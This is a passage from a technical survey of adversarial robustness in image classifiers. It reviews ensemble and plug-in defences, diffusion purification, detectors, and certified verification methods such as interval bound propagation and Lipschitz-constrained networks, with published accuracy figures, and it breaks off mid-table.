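The training settings are a more likely explanation. Hassanin and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 64 images at every depth, and their ResNet-50 baseline ended with no robustness. Xie and colleagues used batches of 4,096 images and cut the learning rate tenfold at three points during training. If the settings are poorly suited to a ResNet-50, extra connections to the early stages could make training easier and so reverse the ranking of the three depths. The two sets of results would then be consistent, because depth would hurt under one group of settings and help under a better one. Researchers could test this by tuning the learning rate separately for each depth, keeping the block type the same, and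 training every network several times, with and without the defensive feature layer. If the plain ResNet-50 then caught up with the shallower networks, the layer would be compensating for poor training settings.

### Combining predictions from many layers

An attack that changes a network's final prediction does not necessarily disrupt its earlier layers. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) attached a linear classifier to each layer of a ResNet-152 and attacked the network's output on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of size 8/255. The classifiers near the end failed, while the earlier ones lost little accuracy. Attacks on an early or middle layer mainly affected nearby layers.

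Their defence uses these classifiers as an ensemble. The network receives four copies of each image, at resolutions from 32 × 32 down to 4 × 4, with random noise, shifts and colour changes. A rule called CrossMax then combines the layers' class scores:

1. subtract each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores
2. subtract each class's highest score across the layers from all scores for that class
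3. give each class its third-highest remaining score, and predict the class with the highest result.

CrossMax keeps a single fooled layer from determining the outcome. Suppose four layers score "dog" at 0 and "car" at −4, while a fifth, under attack, scores "dog" at −30 and "car" at 0. Averaging gives −6 for "dog" and −3.2 for "car", so the attack succeeds. CrossMax gives 0 for "dog" and −4 for "car", so the answer remains "dog".

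Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that an ensemble of three such networks, without adversarial training, reached about 72% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. A little adversarial training raised the scores to 78% and 51%, above the best published results at the time. The CIFAR-10 tests used only 128 images, which gives a standard error of about four points.

But the layer experiment shows only that an attack on one layer rarely fools the others. An attacker who knows the defence can target many layers at once. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) did this in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, after checking whether the original test was strong enough. They rebuilt the network's final layer so that every image had an adversarial example within the allowed perturbation. The original attack found one for only 60% of the images,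 so it was too weak to measure the defence.

They then trained the defence with its designers' code and attacked it at 8/255. The largest obstacle was CrossMax, which masks gradients, so they built the adversarial examples on a copy of the network that averages the layers' scores instead, and transferred them to the real network. The table shows the defence's accuracy as they improved the attack.

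| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD built on the averaging copy | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps and draws and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this attack and a similar one using Auto-PGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

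The tests used 100 images, so the final figures are uncertain by about three points, which is small compared with the fall. The defence kept some robustness, but far less than adversarial training provides. Zhang and colleagues could not test the larger ensembles or the adversarially trained versions because the designers had not released them. The 72% and 78% results therefore have not been re-tested directly, but they relied on the same CrossMax rule and the same kind of evaluation.

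The first version of this re-test also had a serious error. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured the budget from the previous round's output instead of from the original image. Fort (2025) showed in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the perturbations could therefore reach 160/255. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the mistake. For the corrected results above, they saved the adversarial images and checked them with a separate program.

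Fort also measured an accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version that used all 54 layers, under attacks within the correct budget. Even if this figure, which he called preliminary, holds, it is less than half of the 48% originally reported. He adds that some successful attacks changed what people saw. A lecture audience took an attacked picture of a house for a road, as the network did. The demonstration was informal and used two images and a short list of possible answers, so it cannot show how often such cases occur.

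The defence had seemed credible partly because unrestricted attacks on it produced recognisable pictures of the target class, as they often do with robust networks. Zhang and colleagues' result shows that a network can have this property and still resist few attacks.

### Plug-in modules for adversarially trained networks

Most recent work of this kind adds small modules to adversarially trained networks instead of trying to replace adversarial training, as earlier work did. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these modules with its own, A3.

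A3 rescales the channels near the end of the network. A small learned layer computes a mask m for each channel, with values close to 0 or 1. If s₁ is the total size of all the activations and s₂ the total size of those the mask selects, the module computes

f = ln(1 + s₂) / ln(1 + s₁) and r = f·m + (1 − f)·(1 − m).

The module then weakens each channel by multiplying it by 1 − r. During training, it also makes an amplified copy, multiplied by 1 + r. An extra loss penalises the network whenever the weakened version does worse on an attacked image than the amplified version does on the clean one. Another loss makes the weakened version's class scores similar for clean and attacked images, and different from the amplified version's. At test time, the network uses only the weakened version.

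The table shows results for a PGD-trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, at 8/255. CAS and CIFS suppress channels that appear vulnerable, FSR is meant to repair such features, and FPCM adjusts their high- and low-frequency parts.

| Module | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 49.1% | 44.3% |
| CAS | 82.5% | 50.0% | 43.4% |
| CIFS | 80.6% | 51.3% | 43.7% |
| FSR | 82.8% | 51.5% | 45.9% |
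| FPCM | 85.5% | 49.9% | 46.1% |
| A3, switched off after training | 85.1% | 51.6% | 46.7% |
| A3 | 84.4% | 58.7% | 47.3% |

CAS and CIFS look useful under PGD-20 but make the network slightly worse under AutoAttack. A3 gains 9.5 points under PGD-20 but only 3.0 under AutoAttack.

The results with A3 switched off help explain the difference. Training with A3 made the rest of the network about 2.4 points more robust under both attacks. Switching A3 on at test time added another 7.1 points under PGD-20 but 0.6 under AutoAttack, so the rescaling seems mainly to make PGD less effective. Most of the gain under AutoAttack comes from the extra training losses. An attacker could test this further by building adversarial examples with A3 switched off and transferring them to the full network, as Zhang and colleagues did with CrossMax.

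A3 raised the accuracy of WRN-34-10 under AutoAttack from 48.2% to 51.6%. This gain is modest but useful, since A3 adds less than 1% to the computation for each image. Simpler changes to training can achieve more. Weight averaging added about six points to an 18-layer network in Pan and Yao's benchmark, and it is unclear how much A3 would add to that.

Adding more A3 modules does not necessarily help. With A3 in both of the last two stages of the ResNet-18, accuracy under AutoAttack fell to 36.9%, well below that of the network without the module. Gonçalves and colleagues tested A3 on networks with 18 and 34 layers, so its effect on much deeper ones is still unknown.

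## Cleaning or screening inputs before classification

Defenders can avoid changing a trained network by cleaning each image before classification or by using a detector to reject suspicious images. Cleaning has not matched the best adversarial training under white-box ℓ∞ attacks, and most detectors with strong published results were tested too weakly. Diffusion purification, the best-known cleaning method, at first seemed to keep about 71% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255, but in later tests its accuracy was roughly 40 to 46%.

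### Compression, resizing and autoencoders

The simplest cleaning steps save the image as a JPEG, blur it, or shrink it and enlarge it again. All discard fine detail, which can destroy a perturbation made without them in mind. But blurring and resizing are differentiable, so an attacker can compute gradients through them. JPEG compression rounds values, which blocks the gradient, but the attacker can use BPDA and treat the compression as if it left the image unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that the output of JPEG compression and simple filters stays close to the input, which explains why this substitution works.

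*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested input cleaning on AI agents that read web-shop pages as images. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who did not know about the defence and 8.3% against one who did. With added random noise, accuracy was 39.6% and 12.1% respectively. The test used only 60 pages, but the drops are much larger than the sampling error.

An autoencoder compresses an image into a code and rebuilds it from that code, ideally without the perturbation. Nie, Guo and colleagues tested one in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), using a classifier that sorted portraits by whether the person wore glasses. Accuracy was 99.4% on clean images and 0% under a BPDA attack at 16/255. With a purifier based on another kind of image generator, accuracy was 75.0% under attack but only 94.0% on clean images. A reconstruction accurate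 enough to keep every useful detail can also keep the perturbation.

### How diffusion purification works

Nie and colleagues used existing diffusion models, which normally generate pictures from random noise, to clean images instead. Their method, DiffPure, works as follows:

1. Add noise to the input x up to a chosen time t*, giving x(t*) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · z. Here z is Gaussian noise, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as t* rises from 0 to 1.
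2. Run the model's reverse process from t* back to 0. Each step removes some of the noise that the model predicts and adds a little fresh noise.
3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

The noise has to be strong enough to mask the perturbation but weak enough to leave the object recognizable. For CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues mainly used t* = 0.1, or 100 of the model's 1,000 steps. With the usual noise schedule, α is then about 0.90 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32, on a scale where pixel values run from −1 to 1. A perturbation of 8/255 changes a value by at most 0.06 on that scale, so the noise is about five times as large. As t* increased, clean accuracy fell steadily, while robust accuracy rose and then fell.

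Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and adversarial images closer together. They also bounded the distance between the purified image and the clean original by the length of the perturbation plus two terms that grow with t*. This bound is never smaller than the perturbation, so it does not prove that purification removes any of the perturbation.

In its first tests, DiffPure nevertheless outperformed adversarial training. Nie and colleagues ran AutoAttack on 512 images from each dataset, averaging gradients over 20 random purifications. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a WRN-28-10 behind DiffPure reached 70.6% robust accuracy, compared with 65.2% for the best adversarially trained network of the same architecture without extra real images. On ImageNet at 4/255, a ResNet-50 reached 40.9%, compared with 37.9%. The method needed no adversarial examples or retraining.

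### Why the attack is hard to compute

In a white-box attack on DiffPure, the gradient has to pass back through every denoising step, each of which runs the whole diffusion network. Even if that network had only 30 layers, 100 steps would put 3,000 layers in front of a 28-layer classifier. Ordinary backpropagation stores intermediate results for every layer, so memory use grows with the number of steps.

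Attackers have four ways around the memory problem:

- BPDA skips the purifier on the backward pass. This works poorly here, because a diffusion model changes even clean images considerably.
- The adjoint method, which Nie and colleagues used, recovers the gradient by solving a second equation backwards from the output. It needs little memory, but numerical errors can make the gradient inaccurate.
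- A surrogate process replaces the full set of denoising steps with a few larger ones and computes the gradient through those.
- Checkpointing stores only the image and the random noise at each step, then recomputes the step when the gradient reaches it. The gradient is exact, but the computation takes about twice as long.

The output is also random, so the attacker must average the gradient over many purifications. With 100 denoising steps per purification, an attack with 200 steps and 20 purifications per step runs the diffusion network 400,000 times per image, not counting backward passes. Some researchers therefore still choose the less demanding test. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), for example, used BPDA because exact gradients required too much computation.

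### What better attacks found

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, changed only how the attack computed its gradient. DiffPure's accuracy under PGD with averaged gradients was 74.4% with the adjoint method and 46.8% with a surrogate process. AutoAttack, the standard test for ordinary classifiers, was much weaker here than PGD, reducing accuracy only to 63.6% with surrogate gradients.

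Later teams used exact gradients. The table shows successive results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) found that neither more attack steps nor more purifications per step further lowered the accuracy they measured. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) averaged the classifier's output over 50 purifications. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) took a majority vote over ten.

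| Test | Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | BPDA | 81.4% |
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | 70.6% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD, surrogate gradients | 46.8% |
| Li and colleagues | PGD, exact gradients | 45.8% |
| Du and colleagues | Auto-PGD, exact gradients, average of 50 purifications | 42.8% |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, exact gradients, majority of 10 purifications | 39.5% |

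The tests used different image samples and classifiers, so differences of a few points between the later results mean little. For example, Lee and Kim measured 51.1% when they replaced WRN-28-10 with WRN-70-16. The fall from above 70% to the forties is much larger. On ImageNet, Du and colleagues tested 100 images and reduced the ResNet-50's accuracy from the original 40.9% to 22%.

Other purifiers lost more accuracy. An energy-based model, which cleans an image in 1,500 small random steps, kept 49.8% accuracy under BPDA in Du and colleagues' tests but only 6.1% under an attack using exact gradients. Lee and Kim reduced the accuracy of DISCO, which predicts clean pixel values with a neural network, from 47.2% to 0%.

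Nie and colleagues found that removing the fresh noise from the reverse process cut robust accuracy from 70.6% to 39.9%. When Li and colleagues made a similar change and attacked using exact gradients, accuracy fell only from 45.8% to 41.2%. Most of the noise's apparent benefit therefore probably came from the weakness of the original attack.

Keeping the purified image close to the input can do harm. GDMP, a variant of DiffPure, steers each denoising step towards the original image. Lee and Kim compared two ways of measuring closeness with no steering at all:

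| Steering | Clean accuracy | BPDA | PGD, surrogate gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7% | 75.2% | 38.4% |
| Mean squared error | 90.0% | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| Structural similarity | 93.8% | 74.0% | 6.9% |

Steering improved clean accuracy and seemed to hardly reduce robustness when tested with BPDA. However, the stronger attack showed that steering had made the defence much weaker, presumably because it restored the perturbation along with the useful detail.

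In Lee and Kim's tests, adding a diffusion purifier lowered an adversarially trained network's score from 69.0% to 58.2%. Nie and colleagues had reported a gain from combining purification with adversarial training.

### Counting random failures

A randomised defence may classify the same image correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Wang, Fu and colleagues (*DiffHammer*, 2024) argued that testing with a single purification understates the risk from an attacker who can submit an image repeatedly. Kassis and colleagues therefore also counted an attack as successful if any of ten purifications led to a wrong answer. By this measure, DiffPure's accuracy was 17.2%.

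That figure is relevant to a spam filter that allows unlimited attempts, but it is not comparable with the robust accuracy of a classifier without randomness. If the system classifies an image correctly 90% of the time, it will be correct on all ten of ten independent attempts only 35% of the time. The attack also checked for a failure at each of up to 100 steps, which allowed many more chances for a random error. The majority vote's 39.5% is a fairer comparison and is close to Du and colleagues' result.

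Chance failures in purification have distorted other published figures. *DiffAttack* (2023) reported reducing DiffPure's accuracy to 46.9%. When Du and colleagues ran the same attack and classified its saved images using 50 purifications each, accuracy was 61.6%. An evaluation can overstate a random defence's strength by using poor gradients, or understate it by counting the first unlucky purification.

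Programming errors can also weaken attacks on diffusion-based purifiers. Kassis and colleagues found that some earlier attacks probably ran the diffusion model at slightly different times on the forward and backward passes because of rounding, so they computed the gradient of a slightly different purifier. A more serious error affected the evaluation of MimicDiffusion, which starts from pure noise and uses the input only to steer the denoising. The original attack did not compute gradients through the steering, even though the input could affect the output only through that step. MimicDiffusion's reported robust accuracy was 92.7%, but it fell to 25.8% under a majority vote when the attack included the missing gradients.

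Kassis and colleagues then designed an attack for the majority vote. It learns filters that blend neighbouring pixels, so the perturbation changes broad areas smoothly and the noise added by the defence hides less of it. The attack reduced accuracy to about 3% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet. It also defeated DiffPure with an adversarially trained classifier behind it. These results reveal a weakness, but they are not comparable with scores at 8/255 because the attack limits the change by a measure of visual similarity instead of an ℓ∞ budget.

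### Improved purifiers and their cost

Li and colleagues responded to the criticism by retraining the diffusion model. An ordinary diffusion model learns to remove only random noise from images. Their model, ADBM, also receives adversarial perturbations during training and learns to remove both, while the classifier stays fixed. Under the same exact-gradient attack, with a WRN-70-16, ADBM scored 47.7%, a modest gain over DiffPure's 42.2%. The best adversarially trained WRN-70-16 in the comparison scored 70.7% under AutoAttack.

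They also argued that attackers often cannot see the purifier. On a dataset of photographed house numbers, DiffPure averaged 92.2% accuracy under four black-box attacks and ADBM 93.2%, compared with 81.4% for the best adversarially trained network. But the only transfer attack used examples built against the unprotected classifier. An attacker who suspected purification could put a public diffusion model in front of the substitute model when building examples, so hiding the purifier may protect less than these figures suggest.

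Lee and Kim proposed eight rounds of purification, with less noise in the early rounds. This raised accuracy with a WRN-28-10 from 46.8% to 55.8%, but they had to use surrogate gradients, which may overstate the result. *TARO* (2026) reported that standard purifiers scored 0.0% under Kassis and colleagues' smooth attack and that its own method was substantially more robust. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) used AutoAttack with exact gradients so that its results could be compared with adversarial training, but acknowledged evidence that PGD with averaging is stronger against diffusion defences. New purifiers need independent tests with the stronger attack before their scores count as progress.

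Computation time was originally a serious obstacle to purification. On one graphics processor, Nie and colleagues needed 10.6 seconds to purify and classify a CIFAR-10 image, compared with 0.055 seconds without purification. An ImageNet image took 17.1 seconds at t* = 0.15. Li and colleagues found that a sampler that adds no fresh noise could reduce the 100 denoising steps to one. Clean accuracy fell from 93.5% to 91.8%, and robust accuracy stayed at about 41%. At the original speed per step, purification would then take about a tenth of a second.

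Other improvements increase computation time again. Lee and Kim's method uses 470 denoising steps and repeats the procedure ten times for each prediction. At the same speed, and without parallel processing, one CIFAR-10 image would take about eight minutes.

### Detectors and attackers who target them

Many detectors apply a statistical test to the network's internal features and reject images with unusual values. A fair evaluation must count rejecting a clean image as an error, because otherwise a system that rejected every image would be rated perfectly robust.

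An attacker who knows about the detector can include it in the attack. If D(x′) is the detector's suspicion score and τ the threshold for rejection, the attacker can minimise

−L(x′, y) + c · max(0, D(x′) − τ),

where L is the classifier's loss for the correct label y and c sets the weight of the second term. That term disappears once the detector accepts the image. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten detectors and bypassed all of them. Many failed even when the attacker did not know which defence was in use. The properties that supposedly marked adversarial examples belonged to particular attacks and not to adversarial examples in general.

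### Why strong detection implies strong classification

Detection seems easier than classification because the system does not have to recover the correct label. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the advantage is limited. Suppose that a detector is robust at distance ε: it labels a clean image x correctly, and it either rejects or correctly labels every image within ε of x. The following classifier is then robust at distance ε/2:

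1. Run the detector on the input x̂. If it accepts x̂, output its label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search for any image x′ within ε/2 of x̂ that it accepts, and output the label of x′.

The search always succeeds when x̂ is within ε/2 of x, because x itself is within the search radius and the detector accepts it. Any image x′ that the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x. Since the detector accepts x′ and is robust up to ε, the label it gives x′ must be correct. The same argument applies to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

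The theorem does not turn a good detector into a usable classifier, because finding an accepted image, or proving that none exists, can require an intractable search through a neural network's inputs. It also does not rule out good detectors, since unlimited computation at test time might make robust classification easier. Tramèr considers this unlikely, though he does not prove it, because nobody knows how to use such computation to gain robustness, and existing robust classifiers seem to lack training data more than computing power.

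The reduction is most useful for checking published claims. Tramèr compared the claimed accuracy of each of 14 detectors at ε with the accuracy of the best known classifier at ε/2. For 12 of them, the claim implied a classifier far better than any that existed. One CIFAR-10 detector had a claimed accuracy of 75% at an ℓ2 budget of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at 1.45, where the best classifier reached 30%. Most of the 12 were tested only against fixed attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector, so weak testing is a much more likely explanation than a breakthrough.

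A converse theorem shows that a defender can turn a classifier robust at ε/2 into a detector robust at ε by rejecting any input within ε/2 of an image that the classifier labels differently. The detector's clean accuracy may fall to the classifier's robust accuracy. Methods with provable guarantees come close to the theorem's limit. On CIFAR-10, one classifier had a certified accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and a practical detector reached 37% at 8/255.

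## Guaranteed robustness and the effect of depth

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the budget can change a network's prediction for a particular image. Depth affects the three main kinds of certificate differently. Bounds computed layer by layer loosen quickly as a network gets deeper. Networks designed to have a Lipschitz constant of 1 keep a valid bound at any depth, but seem to gain little accuracy beyond about 32 layers. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. Its guarantee does not depend on depth, but it needs thousands of network runs per image. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, certified accuracy is still about half the best accuracy measured under attack.

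### What a certificate proves

A network that resists one attack may fail against a stronger one, but a robustness certificate remains valid whatever new attacks appear, as *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) points out. Each certificate applies to one image, one norm and one perturbation budget.

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a certificate proves that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a network classifies a truck as a cat, a certificate guarantees only that it will also classify every nearby image as a cat. Certified accuracy therefore counts only images that the network classifies correctly and for which the proof succeeds.

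Many verifiers are incomplete and may return "unknown", so a failed proof does not mean that an adversarial example exists. A complete verifier with enough time either proves robustness or finds an adversarial example, but this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known algorithm is fast on every network.

### Carrying intervals through the layers

Interval bound propagation (IBP) replaces every value in the network with an interval guaranteed to contain it. For a linear layer with weight matrix W and bias b, input intervals with centres c and half-widths r produce output intervals with centres Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the entries of W. For a ReLU, IBP applies the function to both ends of the interval.

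For example, a network might have one input x, which the attacker can set anywhere between 0 and 1, and two hidden layers of two units each. Its output g is the correct class's score minus the score of the only other class.

| Value | Actual range | Interval bound |
|---|---|---|
| a = ReLU(x) | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| b = ReLU(1 − x) | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| c = ReLU(a + b) | always 1 | 0 to 2 |
| d = ReLU(a − b) | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
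| g = c − d + 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | −0.5 to 2.5 |

The bound on c is too wide because IBP treats a and b as independent. It allows both to be 1 at once, although b is always 1 − a. The output layer adds the same kind of error again. The widest interval grows from 1 to 2 to 3, while no actual range is wider than 1. The network is robust, since the correct class always leads by at least 0.5. But the interval for g includes negative numbers, so the proof fails.

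*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller et al., 2023) works out how fast this error grows in networks of linear layers. The exact half-widths of the outputs are |W_L⋯W₁|r, whereas IBP gives |W_L|⋯|W₁|r. Multiplying the matrices first lets positive and negative terms cancel, but IBP takes absolute values at every layer, which prevents this.

Mao and colleagues define tightness as the ratio of the exact interval's width to the width of the interval computed by interval bound propagation (IBP). For random weights and 500 hidden units, tightness averages about 0.056 over two layers. Over L layers, it is at most 0.056 raised to the power L/2, with the exponent rounded down. The IBP interval is therefore at least 2 × 10¹¹ times as wide as the exact one for 18 layers and 2 × 10³¹ times as wide for 50. In experiments, tightness also fell exponentially with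 depth in random ReLU networks.

### Tighter relaxations and branch and bound

A tighter method keeps each value as a linear function of the input, which preserves the relationship between a and b. In the example, a = x and b = 1 − x, so c is exactly 1. The ReLU that produces d is harder, because its input z = a − b = 2x − 1 can be negative or positive. If z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the ReLU never rises above the straight line joining its two end points:

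ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

With l = −1 and u = 1, the right-hand side is (z + 1)/2 = x. So d is at most x, and g is at least 1 − x + 0.5. This is never below 0.5, which proves that the network is robust.

The line is still only an approximation. At x = 0.5, it allows d to be as large as 0.5 when the true value is 0. In a deep network, such errors widen the ranges of later values, which loosens the approximations in later layers too.

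The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, reduces the errors in two ways. Any line αz with a slope between 0 and 1 lies below the ReLU, so the program adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent to tighten the final bound. If the proof still fails, it uses branch and bound, picking a ReLU whose input z could have either sign and treating the two signs as separate cases. The ReLU's output is 0 in one case and z in the other, so neither case needs an approximation for that unit. The network is robust if the proof succeeds in every case.

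With k uncertain ReLUs, there can be 2ᵏ cases, or more than a million for k = 20. Depth makes this worse because a deeper network usually has more ReLUs, and looser bounds leave more of them uncertain.

### Network sizes in the 2026 competition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) compared 13 verifiers, and α,β-CROWN came first. The table shows how many questions it settled for several groups of image classifiers, with either a proof or an adversarial example.

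| Networks | Weights | Questions settled |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| ResNets with 19 and 21 layers, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| ResNet with 19 layers, Tiny-ImageNet | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| Transformers with 2 and 3 layers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |

The VGG-16 result does not show that verifiers can handle every network with 138 million weights, because the test questions ranged from changes to a single pixel to changes to the whole image, and changing only a few pixels leaves the sign of most ReLU inputs known. The transformers have less than a thousandth as many weights, but the attacker could change every pixel value by 1/255, and attention is harder to bound than a ReLU. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the ResNet and transformer sets, left out questions that simpler methods could answer, so the success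 rates on those sets understate what verifiers can do on ordinary images.

These ResNets are far shallower than the 94-layer network that holds the CIFAR-10 record for accuracy under attack. Certified training had also made the ResNets easier to verify.

Verifiers can contain errors too. Eight of the 13 returned at least one wrong answer or claimed an adversarial example without supplying a valid one, and α,β-CROWN did so once. A verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, but this result needs independent confirmation. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other tests, and the transformer set is poorly suited to exposing false proofs because its designers had removed the images for which they could find adversarial examples.

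### Training networks that are easier to verify

Certified training minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss, whereas adversarial training uses an attack that may miss the worst case. For each wrong class, bound propagation gives an upper limit on how far its score can exceed the correct class's score. Training computes the loss from these limits and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Interval bound propagation (IBP) works better for this than most methods with tighter bounds, because tighter bounds are harder to optimise.

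IBP training pushes the weights towards patterns in which few terms cancel, so that the interval bounds become nearly exact. This restricts what the network can learn. Mao and colleagues compared several methods on a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255:

| Training | Tightness | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.001 | 81.2% | not reported |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% |
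| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |

IBP-R uses interval bounds only as a mild penalty, and SABR applies them to a small region around an adversarial example instead of the whole budget. Both constrain the network less than full IBP, but their training bounds no longer cover every allowed perturbation, so a separate verifier has to prove robustness after training. The ranking changes at 8/255, where SABR and IBP certify about 31% of images and IBP-R certifies 28%, so tight bounds matter more when the budget is large.

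Extra depth soon stops improving certified accuracy. When Mao and colleagues trained networks of 3 to 13 layers with IBP at 2/255, certified accuracy peaked at 7 layers and then fell. Overfitting cannot explain the decline, because accuracy was measured on the training images. Mao and colleagues attribute it to the stronger restriction that deeper networks need to keep their bounds tight. Widening a 7-layer network by a factor of up to 16 kept improving the fit, with diminishing gains.

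The benefit of width on test images is less certain. Mao and colleagues state that wider networks had higher certified accuracy in every setting, but in their own results, doubling the width under IBP at 8/255 lowered it from 34.2% to 34.0%. Among the networks that Kaulen contributed to the 2026 competition, a wide 7-layer network had a certified accuracy of 60.3% at 2/255, compared with 66.0% for the standard version. But the verifier, which was limited to 1,000 seconds per image, ran out of time on 14.3% of the images for the wide network and 6.6% for the standard one. Their true robust accuracy could therefore be as high as 74.6% and 72.6% respectively, so it is unclear from these tests which network is more robust.

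### Networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1

If the Lipschitz constant is known, one run of the network gives a certificate. Let F(x) be the vector of class scores, with constant L in the ℓ2 norm, and let class y have the highest score. A perturbation δ changes the score vector by some u with ‖u‖ ≤ L‖δ‖. The lead of class y over class j changes by u_y − u_j, which is at most √2‖u‖ in size. The prediction therefore cannot change while √2·L‖δ‖ is smaller than the lead over the runner-up, so the certified radius is

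(F_y − max_{j≠y} F_j) / (√2·L).

With L = 1 and top scores of 2.0 and 1.5, the radius is 0.5/√2, or about 0.35.

A large lead does not guarantee robustness unless L is also small. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary ResNet-56 has a lead of 10.2 on a CIFAR-10 image, but a perturbation of length 0.07 removes it. A network with L = 1 certifies the same image to a radius of 0.24.

For an ordinary deep network, the product of the layers' constants is far too large to give a useful radius. Designers therefore limit every layer's constant to 1, so that the product cannot exceed 1 at any depth. However, a layer can meet this limit by shrinking everything that passes through it. Over many layers, this would make the gaps between the class scores, and therefore the certified radii, tiny. It would also make the training gradient vanish, as in the plain deep networks that Kumano and colleagues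 analysed.

Orthogonal layers avoid this shrinkage because their weight matrices satisfy WᵀW = I, so they preserve the length of every vector. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) builds such layers from reflections. Other designs use matrix exponentials or add a penalty for departing from orthogonality.

The activation function also matters. A ReLU network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but the weight matrices before and after the ReLUs each have a Lipschitz constant of √2. Scaling both constants down to 1 halves the output to |x|/2. MaxMin, which sorts values in pairs, avoids this. Given x/√2 and −x/√2, it returns |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2, and a final layer with weights 1/√2 and −1/√2 recovers |x| exactly.

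Residual blocks can solve the same problem without giving up ReLUs. An ordinary block, x + F(x), can have a constant above 1, but the block

x − (2/‖W‖²) · Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b)

never does. With a single input, W = 1 and b = 0, it computes x − 2ReLU(x) = −|x| at full slope. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that residual ReLU networks with constant 1 can approximate any function with that constant, at least when there is a single output. The theorem does not say how many layers a given function needs or whether training will find it.

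### Certified accuracy by depth

*Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023) reports the first useful certificates on ImageNet from a deterministic method. Its network, LiResNet, has no activation function in the residual branch, so the shortcut and branch form a single linear map. The method can bound this map's Lipschitz constant directly instead of adding the branch's constant to the shortcut's, which is 1.

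*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this approach to two billion weights. Training updates each matrix within the set of orthogonal matrices, so it doesn't need a compute-heavy correction at every step. Instead of using convolutions, the network shifts some channels by one position, which also preserves length.

The depth experiments used 400 ImageNet classes and an ℓ2 perturbation budget of 1. The first two columns of results are for networks with a fixed width of 2,048 channels. In the last two, width shrinks as depth grows, so that every network has about a billion weights.

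| Layers | Clean, fixed width | Certified, fixed width | Clean, fixed size | Certified, fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 30.7% | 22.4% | 49.5% | 28.6% |
| 16 | 43.5% | 24.7% | 50.4% | 29.2% |
| 32 | 45.8% | 26.2% | 51.7% | 30.0% |
| 64 | 47.0% | 26.9% | 51.2% | 29.6% |
| 128 | 47.5% | 26.8% | 50.1% | 28.9% |

At a fixed width, certified accuracy rises by 3.8 points from 8 to 32 layers and by less than one point after that. At a fixed size, 32 layers does best, but the results do not establish it as the best depth. Both experiments include the same 128-layer network, with 2,048 channels and about a billion weights, yet its two certified scores differ by 2.1 points. Hu and colleagues do not explain this difference, which is larger than any gap between depths at a fixed size. The effect of width is clearer. At 32 layers, going from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy from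 22.9% to 30.0%.

On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each budget. BRONet is the network built from reflections.

| Network | Weights | Certified at ℓ2 36/255 | Certified at ℓ2 1 |
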